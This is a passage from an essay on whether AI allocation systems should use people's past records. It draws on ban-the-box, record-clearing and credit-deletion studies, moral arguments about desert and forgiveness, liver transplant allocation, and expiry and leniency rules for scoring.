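Ben, a careful rider from the south, loses early booking because of how his neighbours behave. Only careless riders with careful neighbours gain. The platform also does worse, because the riders who book early now miss 9 percent of their shifts instead of 5. This is a failure of selection, and it also weakens incentives, because Ben no longer gets anything for being careful.

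The result depends on the platform's cutoff. If it accepted anyone expected to miss less than 20 percent, both districts would qualify, and the careless riders would gain without any careful rider losing.

### Job applications without the criminal-record question

In the United States, "ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about convictions on job application forms, where applicants used to tick a box. Most still allow a background check later. Supporters hoped the laws would help people with convictions and also reduce racial gaps in employment, because black men are more likely to have a conviction.

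For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a distinctly black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction, then counted how often employers called back.

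Employers that asked about convictions were 63 percent more likely to call applicants without convictions than those with them. Once the law made these employers drop the question, white applicants' advantage over similar black applicants grew from 7 percent to 43 percent. The estimate adjusts for changes over the same months at employers that had never asked.

The draft version, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), gives callback rates for each group at the employers that had to drop the question. The last column subtracts 1.3 percentage points, the general rise in callbacks at employers that had never asked it.

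| Applicant | Callbacks before | Callbacks after | Adjusted change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, with conviction | 8.8% | 15% | +4.9 |
| Black, with conviction | 8.4% | 11% | +1.3 |
| White, no conviction | 13.8% | 15% | −0.1 |
| Black, no conviction | 12.7% | 11% | −3.0 |

Black men without convictions were in Ben's position. They could no longer show employers that they had a clean record, and employers seem to have assumed that they had convictions. White men with convictions gained most.

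Employers also guessed badly about who had a conviction. Using a national survey, Agan and Starr calculate that among men aged 18 to 25 without a degree, 29.4 percent of black men and 24.7 percent of white men had one. Schooling was a much better clue than race. Among young men without a degree, 43 percent of those with a GED, a certificate that replaces a high-school diploma, had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18 percent of those with the diploma itself. Employers gave the GED no significant weight, whether or not the form asked about convictions.

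Because black men are more likely than white men to have a conviction, the law could have helped black men overall. Agan and Starr checked this by applying their adjusted changes to the conviction rates in the survey. The callback rate fell by 1.7 percentage points for black men and rose by 1.1 for white men.

However, the experiment measured callbacks rather than hires, and its applicants were unusual. Half had a conviction, and they applied to every employer in the sample, whereas real people with convictions may avoid employers that ask about criminal records. The experiment is strong evidence that employers guess when they lack a record, but it does not show how many people end up out of work as a result.

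### Effects on employment

Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”*, studied actual employment using a monthly government survey from 2004 to 2014. They compared areas that adopted ban-the-box laws at different times with areas that did not. Their main sample was about 503,000 observations of men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. After a law took effect, black men in this group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job, a fall of 5.1 percent. Hispanic men were an estimated 2.3 points less likely to have one, but the statistical support was weaker.

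The survey did not ask about convictions. If the estimate is right, losses among black men without a record must have outweighed any gains among those with one. Doleac and Hansen also found larger losses when national unemployment was higher. That fits the rider example, since employers with many applicants can be choosier.

They cite similar results for other kinds of information. Bartik and Nelson found that banning employers from checking credit histories reduced the rate at which black job-seekers found work by 7 to 16 percent. Wozniak found that black employment rose when employers required drug tests, presumably because applicants could then prove that they did not use drugs.

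Later research has weakened the employment finding. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a US Census Bureau working paper, corrects errors in the list of ban-the-box laws. With those corrections, the estimate stayed about the same in the survey that Doleac and Hansen used, but a second, much larger survey showed no significant effect. Differences in who took part in the two surveys do not seem to explain the different results.

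*Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) used the original survey but extended the period to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. The sample included about 86,000 observations of black men aged 25 to 34. Kaestner and Wang estimate that the laws reduced this group's employment by 3 to 4 percentage points up to 2014 and raised it by 2 points afterwards, with no statistically significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came largely from laws that covered only state government jobs. These laws affect too few jobs to explain such a large fall, so Kaestner and Wang suspect it may be spurious.

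The laws may also have done little for the people they were meant to help. Rose (2021), in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, linked court and earnings data for about 300,000 people with criminal records in Washington State. Their earnings were about 30 percent lower three years after a first conviction than three years before it. A 2013 Seattle law that delayed employers' questions about convictions made almost no difference to their employment or earnings. One comparison, between people released from prison to the Seattle area and people released elsewhere, could have detected an effect on employment of less than 1 percentage point.

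Rose offers two explanations. Employers could still check records before hiring, and people with convictions may already have been applying mainly to employers that did not mind. Because these laws only delay access to the record, they are limited evidence of what a complete ban would do. A complete ban could produce both larger gains and more guessing about who has a record.

Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, distinguish two provisions that many of these laws combine. A screening ban controls when the employer may ask about a criminal record. A use prohibition stops the employer from withdrawing an offer over a conviction that has too little to do with the job. A rule for AI systems would likewise have to specify whether it restricts the information the system receives or how the system may use it.

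### Clearing a record altogether

Some laws remove the record from background checks instead of delaying when employers can ask about it. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, studied several such laws and found that removing an existing record does not improve employment or earnings on average. City Journal quotes their results for a federal rule that drops charges without a conviction from background checks after seven years, a similar comparison for convictions in Maryland, and Pennsylvania's automatic sealing of charges that did not lead to a conviction. Employment did not detectably rise in any of the three cases.

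Agan and colleagues suggest that a record harms people early, in ways that are difficult to undo. Someone who could not get a good job at 22 has a weaker work history at 29, which employers can still see after the record is gone. Past behaviour then still affects the person's chances through a present trait, as it can with a memoryless allocator.

The exception was gig work through online platforms, where participation rose. Agan and colleagues note that these platforms often screen workers on their criminal records but not on their employment histories. This is probably the most relevant finding for automated allocators, because it suggests that clearing a record helps more when the decision maker has little other information.

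Studies of people who apply to have their records cleared can exaggerate the benefits, since those people may be more determined to find work. Agan, Garin and Koustas (2024), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, avoided this problem by studying a California county that reduced old felonies to misdemeanours, a less serious class of crime. The county did this in an almost random order, and most people did not have to ask. Employment rose among those who had probably requested the change, but not in the larger group whose convictions the county reduced on its own initiative.

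This is surprising because 72 percent of the hiring professionals surveyed by Agan and colleagues said they were more likely to hire someone with a misdemeanour than someone with a felony. The survey, reported in the appendix to the study of record clearing, covered 382 professionals who knew their firm's background checks. Either their stated preference has little effect on hiring, or the change comes too late to help.

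### Credit reports after deletion

Lenders use past defaults mainly to predict who will repay. In 2012 Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of its adults. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) used machine learning to predict each person's risk of default with and without the deleted information, then compared how much people borrowed before and after the deletion.

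Without the information, defaulters looked safer and people who had never defaulted looked riskier. Borrowing rose by 11.8 percent among people whose predicted risk fell and dropped by 6.4 percent among those whose predicted risk rose. Total borrowing fell by 3.5 percent, because the people who now looked riskier had accounted for much more of it. Liberman and colleagues also estimate that the deletion reduced the combined gains of borrowers and lenders, under several assumptions about how lenders set prices.

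Predicted risk rose most for poorer people who had repaid their debts but had short borrowing histories. Like Ben, they had little except a clean record to distinguish them from riskier people. Seth Zimmerman, one of the researchers, says in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that policies restricting information often hurt the kinds of people they are meant to help. That is too pessimistic as a summary of the Chilean results, because poorer defaulters were also among those who gained most.

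A similar change in the United States produced a similar split between winners and losers. In 2017 credit bureaus removed court judgments over unpaid debts and other public records, except bankruptcies, from consumer reports. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people who lost such an entry were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Among people who had never had an entry, credit shifted from parts of the market where entries had been common to parts where they had been rare.

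US credit reports drop bankruptcies after seven or ten years, depending on the type. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (2022) studies the effect on car loans, using data from the credit bureau TransUnion. When a bankruptcy flag was removed, the borrower's credit score rose by 17 points, the interest rate on new loans fell by about 0.23 percentage points and borrowing rose by $18. Removing the flags transfers roughly $19 million a year to people with old bankruptcies and causes an overall welfare loss of about $598,000, or 3 cents for each dollar transferred. The loss is probably small because car lenders still have at least seven years of newer evidence about the borrower.

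Easier credit does not always leave borrowers better off. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, followed people whose bankruptcies were removed from their credit reports after ten years. Their scores rose at first, and they got more bank cards with higher total limits. Later, their scores were lower and they missed more payments than predicted by their original scores, which took the bankruptcy into account. The bankruptcy record was therefore still useful to lenders choosing borrowers after ten years. Because these borrowers did worse than even their original scores predicted, the extra credit itself may have got some of them into trouble.

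These studies mostly concern defaults and bankruptcies that had already happened, so they provide little evidence on whether people repay less when they expect the record to disappear sooner. Bos and Liberman found that when a policy change in Sweden removed past defaults from public view earlier, borrowers were more likely to have a job and earned more. They point out that fear of losing work may encourage borrowers to repay, but that losing work also makes a financial setback worse, particularly for vulnerable households. They did not measure how much repayment would fall without that fear.

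### Proxies in an AI allocator

A trained model does not need any theory about groups to repeat this pattern. It only has to fit the data it has. Suppose the delivery platform trains a simple model to predict the percentage of shifts each rider will miss. With the records included, the model learns

expected misses = 5 + 20 × (1 if careless) + 0 × (1 if from the south)

District has no weight, because it adds nothing once the model knows who is careless. If the platform deletes the records and trains the model again, it learns

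expected misses = 9 + 6 × (1 if from the south)

The weight on district rises from 0 to 6 because the share of careless riders is 0.3 higher in the south, and 0.3 × 20 is 6. In general, a remaining input takes on more of the hidden input's weight when the two are more closely related. Deleting district as well may not help if the model's inputs include which restaurants a rider usually collects from.

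The Chilean predictions are the closest evidence on this point, since Liberman and colleagues produced them with machine learning. A model may use different proxies from the ones people use. A model that accurately predicted convictions from the survey data would rely far more on the GED than on race. It would avoid the employers' mistake, but would count the GED against the 57 percent of holders who had no conviction. A model trained on employers' past callbacks could reproduce their prejudice.

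A ban on using people's histories therefore also needs rules about proxies. Memorylessness already requires a list of permitted inputs, and that list could be limited to inputs directly connected to the decision, so that designers cannot add others just because they improve the prediction. The list would have to be short, because inputs that are harmless separately can reveal a person's past when a model combines them.

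The platform can also use the records to train the model but not to make decisions. It trains the first model above, in which district has no weight, and then enters the same value for everyone in place of their record. Since 35 percent of all riders are careless, it enters 0.35, and the model predicts that each rider will miss 12 percent of shifts. Ben is no longer marked down for his neighbours' conduct. But every rider is now over the 10 percent limit, so the platform has to change the limit, draw lots or find a better test. It also needs old records for training, so it couldn't use this method if the law required it to delete them.

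### Auditing a system instead of an employer

Defenders of record bans can reply that the hiring studies show a failure to control employers, and that AI systems are easier to control. The National Employment Law Project (NELP), a workers' rights group, argues that the underlying problem is racism in hiring. It wants governments to act against it and keep the ban-the-box laws.

US law already forbids employers from treating applicants differently by race, even if the generalisation behind it is accurate. But a manager who reads a name cannot forget it, and nobody can inspect the manager's reasons. Record bans are also hard to enforce. Kaestner and Wang point out that an employer can easily run a background check in secret, and that applicants mostly have to discover violations themselves.

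The operator of an AI allocator can remove names from applications before the system receives them and log every input. An auditor can adapt the swap test for memorylessness by changing the applicant's name instead of their history. Agan and Starr had to send applications to more than 4,000 stores to detect a change of about 4 percentage points in the racial gap. An auditor with access to a model could run all 15,000 of their applications through it under both kinds of name and compare each pair of results.

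This reply is convincing for names and other inputs that a designer can remove, but weaker for proxies. Changing Ana's name doesn't change her address, schooling or work history, so the test would miss discrimination that works through them. An auditor looking for proxies should instead compare people in different groups who have equally good records. In the rider example, this comparison reveals the problem, because the predicted rate is 9 percent for careful northerners and 15 percent for careful southerners.

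This test needs the old records, as did the earlier test for proxies. An independent auditor could hold them separately, but people would have to trust the auditor to keep them safe and never pass them back to the platform. If the law requires everyone to delete the records, the platform could still discriminate against careful southerners, and Ben would have no easy way to prove it.

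## Moral arguments for and against using a person's past

An AI system could wrong people by holding old mistakes against them, even if its records were perfect and its predictions accurate, but ignoring everyone's past could wrong those who had behaved well. The evidence on hiring and credit shows who gains and loses when a record is removed, but not whether using the record was fair.

### Answering for one's choices

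The argument from desert is simple:

1. People should bear the foreseeable results of their own voluntary choices.
2. A record of past behaviour can show what a person chose.
3. An allocator may therefore give a person less because of what is in the record.

Luck egalitarians think inequality is unjust when it comes from bad luck but acceptable when it comes from choice. Telling which is which usually requires knowing about a person's past. A system that ignores the past cannot distinguish someone who gambled their money away from someone who lost it through illness, so it can neither penalise the gambler nor compensate the patient.

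In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) objects that luck egalitarianism abandons people in need. She imagines an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. The ambulance crew learns that he was at fault and leaves him to die. On a strict version of the view, he has no claim of justice to their help. A person blinded in a crash they caused would also have no claim to bring a guide dog into the post office, though a person born blind would.

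Anderson would decide what society owes people by the kind of good at stake rather than the cause of their loss. Society should guarantee everyone what they need to live as an equal citizen, including medical care, and let them bear other losses themselves. A smoker with lung cancer would get treatment but no compensation for the dread or the lost enjoyment of life. People could lose their basic liberties only by committing a crime, and even convicted criminals would keep their right to food, shelter and medical care. Anderson does allow a decent income to depend on doing one's job responsibly, so a delivery platform could probably use attendance records, but a hospital could not withhold treatment because of a patient's past behaviour.

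Knight's *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* (2005) replies that none of the philosophers Anderson criticises would leave the driver to die. Knight points out that a humane society will treat uninsured people anyway, which leaves prudent people paying for negligent ones. He proposes making everybody pay for health care through taxes. The state could still bill negligent patients who can afford it, and give prudent patients priority over negligent ones when both need the same scarce treatment.

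Anderson and Knight therefore agree about the driver and disagree mainly about cases of scarcity. If two people need the same liver, Anderson's guarantee can't cover both, and it doesn't settle who should get the liver.

Arneson (1999) holds that a benefit matters more if it is larger, if the recipient is worse off, and if the recipient is less to blame for being badly off. He imagines a park rescue team that can save only schoolchildren caught in an unexpected blizzard, experienced climbers who chose a dangerous route, or tourists who ignored warnings and drank on the way. The park is about to close, so the choice can't influence future visitors. Arneson thinks the climbers and the tourists have weaker claims than the children. The example would be more convincing if the first group were adults, because Arneson also thinks dying young is a greater loss.

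His approach avoids abandoning anyone outright, but it needs numbers that he does not supply. Suppose a treatment would give Ana eight more years and Ben seven, and Ana is partly to blame for her illness. If blame reduces the value of her years by 10 percent, they count as 7.2 and she gets the treatment. If the reduction is 20 percent, they count as 6.4 and Ben gets it. A committee can leave the size of the reduction vague, but the designer of an automated allocator has to specify it.

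### Fairness to contributors

A different argument for using the past concerns the people who did their share:

1. People who enjoy the benefits of a joint effort owe a share of its cost.
2. Free riders take the benefits and leave others to pay their share.
3. An allocator that treats free riders and contributors alike makes the contributors subsidise the free riders.
4. To be fair, the allocator has to take account of who contributed.

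This does not always require a record, as the proportional split in the public fund game showed. Anderson similarly proposes a tax on each packet of cigarettes to cover the extra medical costs, so smokers pay as they smoke and the hospital does not need to ask whether they do. She prefers this to charging patients when they fall ill, because they might be unable to pay for care they need.

The argument also depends on what the record counts as a contribution. Anderson points out that people who look after children or sick relatives often earn little or nothing, although everyone benefits from their work. An allocator that used employment records would treat them like people who preferred not to work. Deliveroo's participation score gave credit only for weekend evenings, when a single parent may find it hardest to leave home. Knight accepts that luck egalitarians have neglected carers, and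 suggests using taxes to pay them for the benefit they provide. On either view, someone has to recognise care as a contribution, and a longer record of paid work would not do that.

### Fair warning

Defenders of records can also appeal to the chance people had to avoid the penalty:

1. People cannot reasonably complain about a penalty that they knew about and could have avoided.
2. A published rule tells people what the allocator will record and how it will respond.
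3. People who break the rule therefore cannot reasonably complain.

This argument would not justify a secret score, a penalty for being ill, or the use of data people supplied for another purpose before the rule existed. It also applies only if someone can explain the policy. The AI allocator in the common-pool game sometimes excluded players just after they had returned a sizeable amount, and they had no published rule that would have let them foresee this.

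Even a clear warning does not justify every penalty. Anderson says that a state may ban people from living in disaster-prone areas, or tax them for doing so, but may not let them live there at their own risk and then refuse to help. She adds that we may not leave someone to die by the road even if they gave us permission. If their permission would not justify leaving them, neither would having warned them. Fair warning is a good defence of a lost bonus or a week of late booking, but not of a penalty from which a person cannot recover.

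### Luck and circumstance

The first argument against using the past challenges the idea that people chose it:

1. It is unfair to penalise people for what they could not control.
2. Genes, upbringing and circumstances influence how people behave.
3. An allocator cannot tell how much control a particular person had.
4. It should therefore not penalise people for their past behaviour.

Alcohol use disorder, for example, is about 50 percent heritable and often follows events such as bereavement or unemployment, according to *Alcohol-related liver disease and access to liver transplantation* (Mega, Franchi and colleagues, 2026). Heritability describes differences across a population, so this figure does not mean that half of anyone's drinking was involuntary. If outside influences excused all bad behaviour, they would also remove the credit for good behaviour, and a rider who never missed a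 shift could not claim to deserve a bonus.

A better objection is that it is hard to measure how much control people had over their past behaviour. *Liver Transplantation for Alcoholics with Terminal Liver Disease*, from 1996, concludes that science cannot assess how far people are personally responsible for becoming alcoholics. The economist John Roemer has proposed adjusting how much society pays towards smokers' medical bills according to how responsible they were for smoking. To do this well for drinkers, an allocator would need to know about their parents, their mental health and the worst events of their lives. Excusing people fairly would therefore require a much more intrusive record than penalising them without considering how responsible they were.

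Luck also affects who suffers the consequences of their behaviour. Mega and colleagues estimate that only 10 to 20 percent of heavy drinkers develop cirrhosis, partly because of genetic differences. If drinking is the fault, a patient who needs a liver is no more at fault than someone who drank just as much but stayed healthy and will never be assessed by an allocation system.

### People change

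Old behaviour may also be a poor guide to what someone is like now:

1. Past behaviour justifies distrusting a person only while it helps to predict what they will do.
2. People change, but the record of what they did stays the same.
3. The case for distrust therefore weakens as the record ages.

Blanchette and Johnson write in *Data retention and the panoptic society* that American rules on juvenile crime records rest on the idea that a child's offence may reflect a passing stage, and that society benefits if young offenders become law-abiding adults. Jacquelyn Burkell, whose research Western News describes, argues that people need to forget parts of their past to construct their own life stories. Her argument supports letting people leave things behind, but it applies more directly to social media than to a bank's files.

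How quickly old behaviour stops being informative is a factual question. In Musto's study, bankruptcies still helped to predict missed payments after ten years, which may weaken the argument that people change. But that finding is an average, and someone who has become reliable is still treated like the average person with the same record. The argument is therefore strongest when the allocator ignores newer evidence.

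People who change also keep some of their obligations. A reformed thief still owes the victim money. An allocator could stop treating an old unpaid loan as a sign of bad character and still expect repayment. Bankruptcy law does cancel debts, but Blanchette and Johnson doubt that forgiveness alone would have produced such laws. Bankruptcy also benefits creditors, because it gathers the debtor's assets and divides them in an orderly way.

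### Errors that prevent their own correction

Some penalties stop people from showing that the allocator was wrong:

1. Records contain errors.
2. A penalty can take away a person's means of earning a better record.
3. One error can therefore do lasting damage.

Suppose a platform suspends anyone who has missed more than 10 percent of their shifts. Ana has worked all five of hers, but the platform wrongly marks one as missed, so her recorded rate is 20 percent. Five more shifts would bring it down to 10 percent, within the limit, but she can't work them while suspended, so it stays at 20 percent. Much the same happened to players under the proportional rule in the common-pool game, where returning nothing once led to permanent exclusion.

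One might answer that the platform should correct its errors and keep the records. A longer record can also help, since one false entry among 100 shifts gives a rate of only 1 percent. But Ana gets that benefit only if she is allowed to work the other 95 shifts.

Medical records can be wrong in the same way. Doctors check for recent drinking by testing for phosphatidylethanol, a marker carried by red blood cells. Ferrarese, Perricone and colleagues (2026), in *Liver Transplantation for Alcohol-Related Liver Disease in 2026*, warn that a transfusion from a donor who drank can make a patient test positive for more than two weeks. They recommend repeating the test and also using a different marker. If a hospital refuses a transplant because of the first result, the patient may die before the test is repeated.

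### Conformity and power

The last argument concerns everyone who knows that a record exists:

1. People who expect others to record and remember everything become more cautious.
2. A democracy needs people who are willing to dissent, experiment and make mistakes.
3. Whoever keeps the records can use them to reward obedience.
4. Permanent records therefore harm society as well as the people in them.

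Blanchette and Johnson argue that people under constant observation come to see themselves as their observers do. They do not measure this effect, and they also accept that people who never answer for their actions will not learn responsibility. In his book *Delete*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger worries about self-censorship. A sceptical review, EPPC's *When Folly Is Forever*, replies that a little self-censorship might do some people good.

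The reply has merit, since a record can deter cheating only if it makes people behave differently. Critics therefore need to say which changes they object to. They have little reason to object when a barber takes more care because customers will remember. They have a stronger case when a rider avoids a strike because it would lower their score, since the rider has lost an important freedom even if the platform runs better.

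This argument is more persuasive when one organisation controls many parts of a person's life, which is a reason for bans on social scoring. It also applies to an AI system that does not use people's past behaviour if its operator still has the records.

### Past drinking as fault and as prediction

Liver transplants are a hard case for these arguments because there are too few livers and a refusal can be fatal. A hospital might consider a patient's past drinking either because it thinks patients who damaged their own livers deserve a transplant less, or because past drinking may predict future drinking, which would reduce the benefit of a transplant.

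Using a person's past to assign fault can favour a different person than using it to predict who will benefit most. Suppose Ana and Ben both need the same donated liver. Ana's drinking caused her disease, but she has stopped and would probably live ten more years with the transplant. Ben inherited his disease, but he often fails to take his medicine and would probably live six. An allocator that penalises people for causing their disease would choose Ben, while one that maximises years of life would choose Ana.

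The case for penalising fault is weak here because nobody can measure how much control the patient had, and the penalty may be death. Hu and Primc (2023), in *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker*, examine a compromise in which responsibility matters only when patients are otherwise equal. How often it would decide who gets the liver depends on how finely the hospital measures everything else. Few patients will tie if the hospital estimates survival to the nearest month, but many will if it rounds to the nearest five years, and fault will then often be decisive. A lottery would break the same ties without judging anyone's past behaviour.

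The case for using predicted benefit is better. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (2025), Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues compare two patients who are equally likely to reject a new liver. One has an immune system that may attack it, and the other may not take the necessary medicine. They argue that the hospital should treat these patients alike because the expected loss is the same.

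One objection to using past behaviour to predict future behaviour is that it punishes people for something they have not done yet. A patient who dies without a transplant never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues accept that it is hard to blame people for future behaviour, but their aim is to save as many years of life as possible, not to assign blame. The patient who gets the liver instead would also have died without it.

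Accuracy is another worry. For example, one AI model predicts harmful drinking after a transplant. Given one patient who will drink harmfully and one who won't, it assigns the first a higher risk about 69 percent of the time. That is far from perfect, but it is close to the figure for the score that many countries use to predict who will die while waiting for a transplant. Of the patients the model flagged, 18 percent did not go on to drink harmfully.

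Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues also surveyed 172 adults in Britain. They told some that an AI system had predicted a problem with a patient's immune system, and others that it had predicted the patient would fail to take medicine. The risk and the system's accuracy were the same in both cases. In the first group, 92 percent found it acceptable to give the patient lower priority, compared with 70 percent in the second. Most respondents also wanted to favour patients who had drunk less in the past, which may mean that some were thinking about fault as well as benefit.

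A hospital that cares only about benefit should also be willing to change its prediction, particularly since treatment can change the behaviour. Ferrarese and colleagues cite a study of early transplants in which estimated five-year survival was 93 percent among patients who never drank harmfully afterwards, 94 percent among those who did but then stopped for good, and 77 percent among those who continued. A relapse is therefore a reason to offer treatment rather than give up on the patient.

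### Six months without alcohol

Many transplant programmes used to require six months of abstinence from alcohol before they would put a patient on the waiting list. According to *Steatotic liver disease and liver transplantation*, the rule was meant to identify both patients who could recover without a transplant and patients who were less likely to drink after one.

Waiting helps some patients recover. Ferrarese and colleagues describe a study of 633 people with advanced alcohol-related cirrhosis, in which abstinence led to a lasting recovery of liver function in about 12 percent within a year and 23 percent within two. A hospital can therefore have purely medical reasons for asking such patients to wait.

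For others, waiting is usually fatal. Mega and colleagues cite a 2011 study of patients with severe alcohol-related hepatitis (liver inflammation) who had not responded to drugs. Six months later, 77 percent of those who had received an early transplant were alive, compared with 23 percent of similar patients who had not. Doctors had chosen the transplant patients very carefully, so other patients might do less well. But a strict six-month rule would have excluded all the transplant patients, and most would have died before they could meet it.

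The evidence that abstinence predicts later drinking is mixed. Obana, Montgomery and colleagues (2026), in *Multifactor Risk Stratification for Post‐Transplant Alcohol Relapse*, studied 383 transplant patients at one American hospital, of whom 21 percent drank again. The odds of relapse were 4 percent lower for each extra month of abstinence before the operation, so six more months would lower a 21 percent risk to about 17 percent. Another analysis in the study found that risk was highest at around nine months of abstinence, which is hard to reconcile with a six-month cutoff. *Alcohol Relapse After Liver Transplantation* notes that studies covering several hospitals found no clear link between the length of abstinence and relapse, although earlier relapses did predict harmful drinking.

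A controlled study in France and Belgium found that 34 percent of patients drank again after an early transplant, compared with 25 percent after a standard one. Ferrarese and colleagues conclude that the six-month abstinence rule has limited predictive value on its own, and favour a fuller assessment by several specialists. Germany generally requires six months of abstinence for alcohol-related cirrhosis, but allows experts to approve exceptions for acute cases.

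Replacing the rule with whatever predicts best would create a different problem, because people could be penalised for traits that are not moral failings. In the study by Obana and colleagues, patients who had not studied beyond high school had less than half the odds of relapse of those with a degree, after adjustment for other factors. The researchers warn that this may reflect how the hospital selected patients. An allocator that followed these data would rank graduates lower.

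### Whether it matters that the allocator is an AI

Most of these arguments apply equally to a committee and a computer. In the British survey, Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues found no significant difference between attitudes to AI and to human transplant committees. But there is an argument for treating machines differently:

1. Institutions that used paper forgot a great deal, because files took up space and were hard to find.
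2. This gave people second chances that nobody had planned.
3. Computers make it cheap to keep and search everything.
4. They therefore remove a protection that people used to have, unless someone deliberately replaces it.

Blanchette and Johnson make this case, and Mayer-Schönberger develops a similar one in *Delete*. Blanchette reviewed that book alongside *Total Recall*, which welcomes the prospect of remembering everything.

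Paper records have sometimes outlasted digital ones, which complicates the argument. Blanchette and Johnson mention a county in New York that still has its first record book, from 1684, but after 21 years could no longer read its computer tapes from 1977. Relying on files being lost or hard to find was also unfair, because it helped a person whose file a clerk had lost but not someone with the same past whose file was easy to find. Losing a file could also destroy evidence that someone was innocent. The argument gives good reason to replace the lost protection, but little reason to prefer paper records.

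Defenders of automated allocators can also argue that machines are better than people at ignoring the past. A fact that a transplant committee could not forget can be withheld from a program, much as names can be removed from job applications, and the program can apply the same rule to every patient. This matters because judgements about who deserves a liver often enter before the formal allocation. Mega and colleagues argue that these judgements influence whom doctors refer and whom hospitals put on the waiting list, and that women and minorities suffer most. They recommend clear protocols to limit this discretion. But an AI system that takes over only the final allocation would not consider patients whom doctors had already turned away.

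Reliable forgetting also requires an operator who wants the records deleted. Copies may survive in backups or in an agent's notes, and a company that deletes its records may lose business to one that keeps them.

Applying one standard everywhere also means that one mistake can get a person rejected everywhere. Suppose five employers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting Ben, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five reject him is 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same AI system with the same record, it is 1 in 10. Real employers share many prejudices, so their mistakes are not fully independent, but their disagreements still give people like Ben another chance.

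## Limited memory: expiry, forgiveness, budgets and rules on context

Designers can deliberately give people the second chances that paper files gave by accident, by building an allocator that keeps only part of the past. It might delete old entries, disregard isolated faults, record what resources people have claimed but not how they behaved, or exclude what they did in other parts of their lives.

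### Expiry and gradual decay

Under an expiry rule, an entry counts in full for a fixed number of periods and then not at all. Under gradual decay, it counts for a little less each period. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 from cheating, certain detection and a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 6 per period was enough if the entry lasted two periods. If the penalty instead starts at 6 and shrinks to a fraction r of its size each period, it is worth

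6 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9r)

A penalty that halves each period (r = 0.5) is worth 9.82, which is slightly too little. At r = 0.52 it is worth 10.15, which is enough.

Short memories can work because distant penalties deter very little. To someone deciding whether to cheat today, losing 6 in ten periods' time is like losing 2.1 now. But when the late penalty comes, it hurts as much as an early one. So an allocator that can detect cheating reliably and penalise it soon gains little from old entries, while the people in the record lose a lot.

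Expiry dates are easy to exploit. Suppose a platform suspends riders who have three violations within 12 weeks. A rider who tracks the dates can commit two every 12 weeks, or eight to nine a year, without being suspended.

Gradual decay has no such date, but it may not erase any information. Suppose a platform halves each rider's score every week and adds 1 for a new violation. Ana has one violation this week, none last week and one the week before, so her score is 1 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.25. In binary that is 1.01, and the digits show her record for each week, starting with the current one. The platform could delete its log and still recover every violation from the exact score. Rounding to the nearest hundredth would hide a single violation after eight weeks, but only if the platform also deleted the unrounded score.

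### Why errors favour leniency

Leniency means letting a first offence go, and forgiveness means restoring good treatment after a punishment. Both matter more when records contain errors. Suppose a platform wrongly marks 5 percent of honest riders as absent each week. If one mark brings a penalty, about 93 percent of honest riders will be penalised at least once in a year. If a penalty requires marks in two successive weeks, only about 11 percent will.

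The lenient rule is slower to catch cheats. A rider who cheats every week, with a 50 percent chance of detection each time, gets a first mark after two weeks on average, but two in a row only after six. Someone who cheats every other week could escape the penalty indefinitely, unless a false mark falls in an honest week.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people handle such errors. They had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each round. In most versions, the computer reversed each player's intended move with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one.

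When cooperating meant giving up 2 points so that the partner gained 8, people were more lenient if errors were possible. Without errors, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 42 percent of the time. That rose to 77 percent with an error rate of 1/16 and 66 percent with a rate of 1/8. Many players said they had assumed that the first defection was a mistake.

The researchers then estimated which strategies people were using and simulated how well each would do against that mix. The table gives average points per game when the error rate is 1/8 and a player gives up 2 points to cooperate.

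| Strategy | Partner gains 8 | Partner gains 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 21.04 | 3.73 |
| Defect forever once either player has defected | 23.99 | 3.02 |
| Copy the partner's last move | 29.01 | 2.40 |
| Defect only after two defections in a row by the partner | 29.67 | 1.53 |
| The same, but defect in the first round | 29.73 | 1.93 |

Leniency works only when cooperation is valuable. When the partner gains only 3, always defecting is the only equilibrium, and a lenient player mostly gets cheated. The bottom row shows that lenient players can be exploited even in the better case, but the exploiter gains only 0.2 percent, and the researchers found nobody using that strategy. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, which succeeded.

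Leniency requires more memory than strictness, because the allocator has to know whether an offence is the first. In games with errors, about two-thirds of players used strategies that depended on more than the previous round, compared with about a quarter in games without errors. Shortening the record to protect people may therefore make it harder for the allocator to forgive them.

An allocator should not copy these strategies too literally. Leniency helps players because it prevents the long exchange of retaliation that one mistaken defection can start. A platform that penalises a rider doesn't start such an exchange, so leniency has less benefit there. It still means that fewer innocent people are penalised, and the size of that benefit depends on the platform's error rate.

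### When erasing defaults improves results

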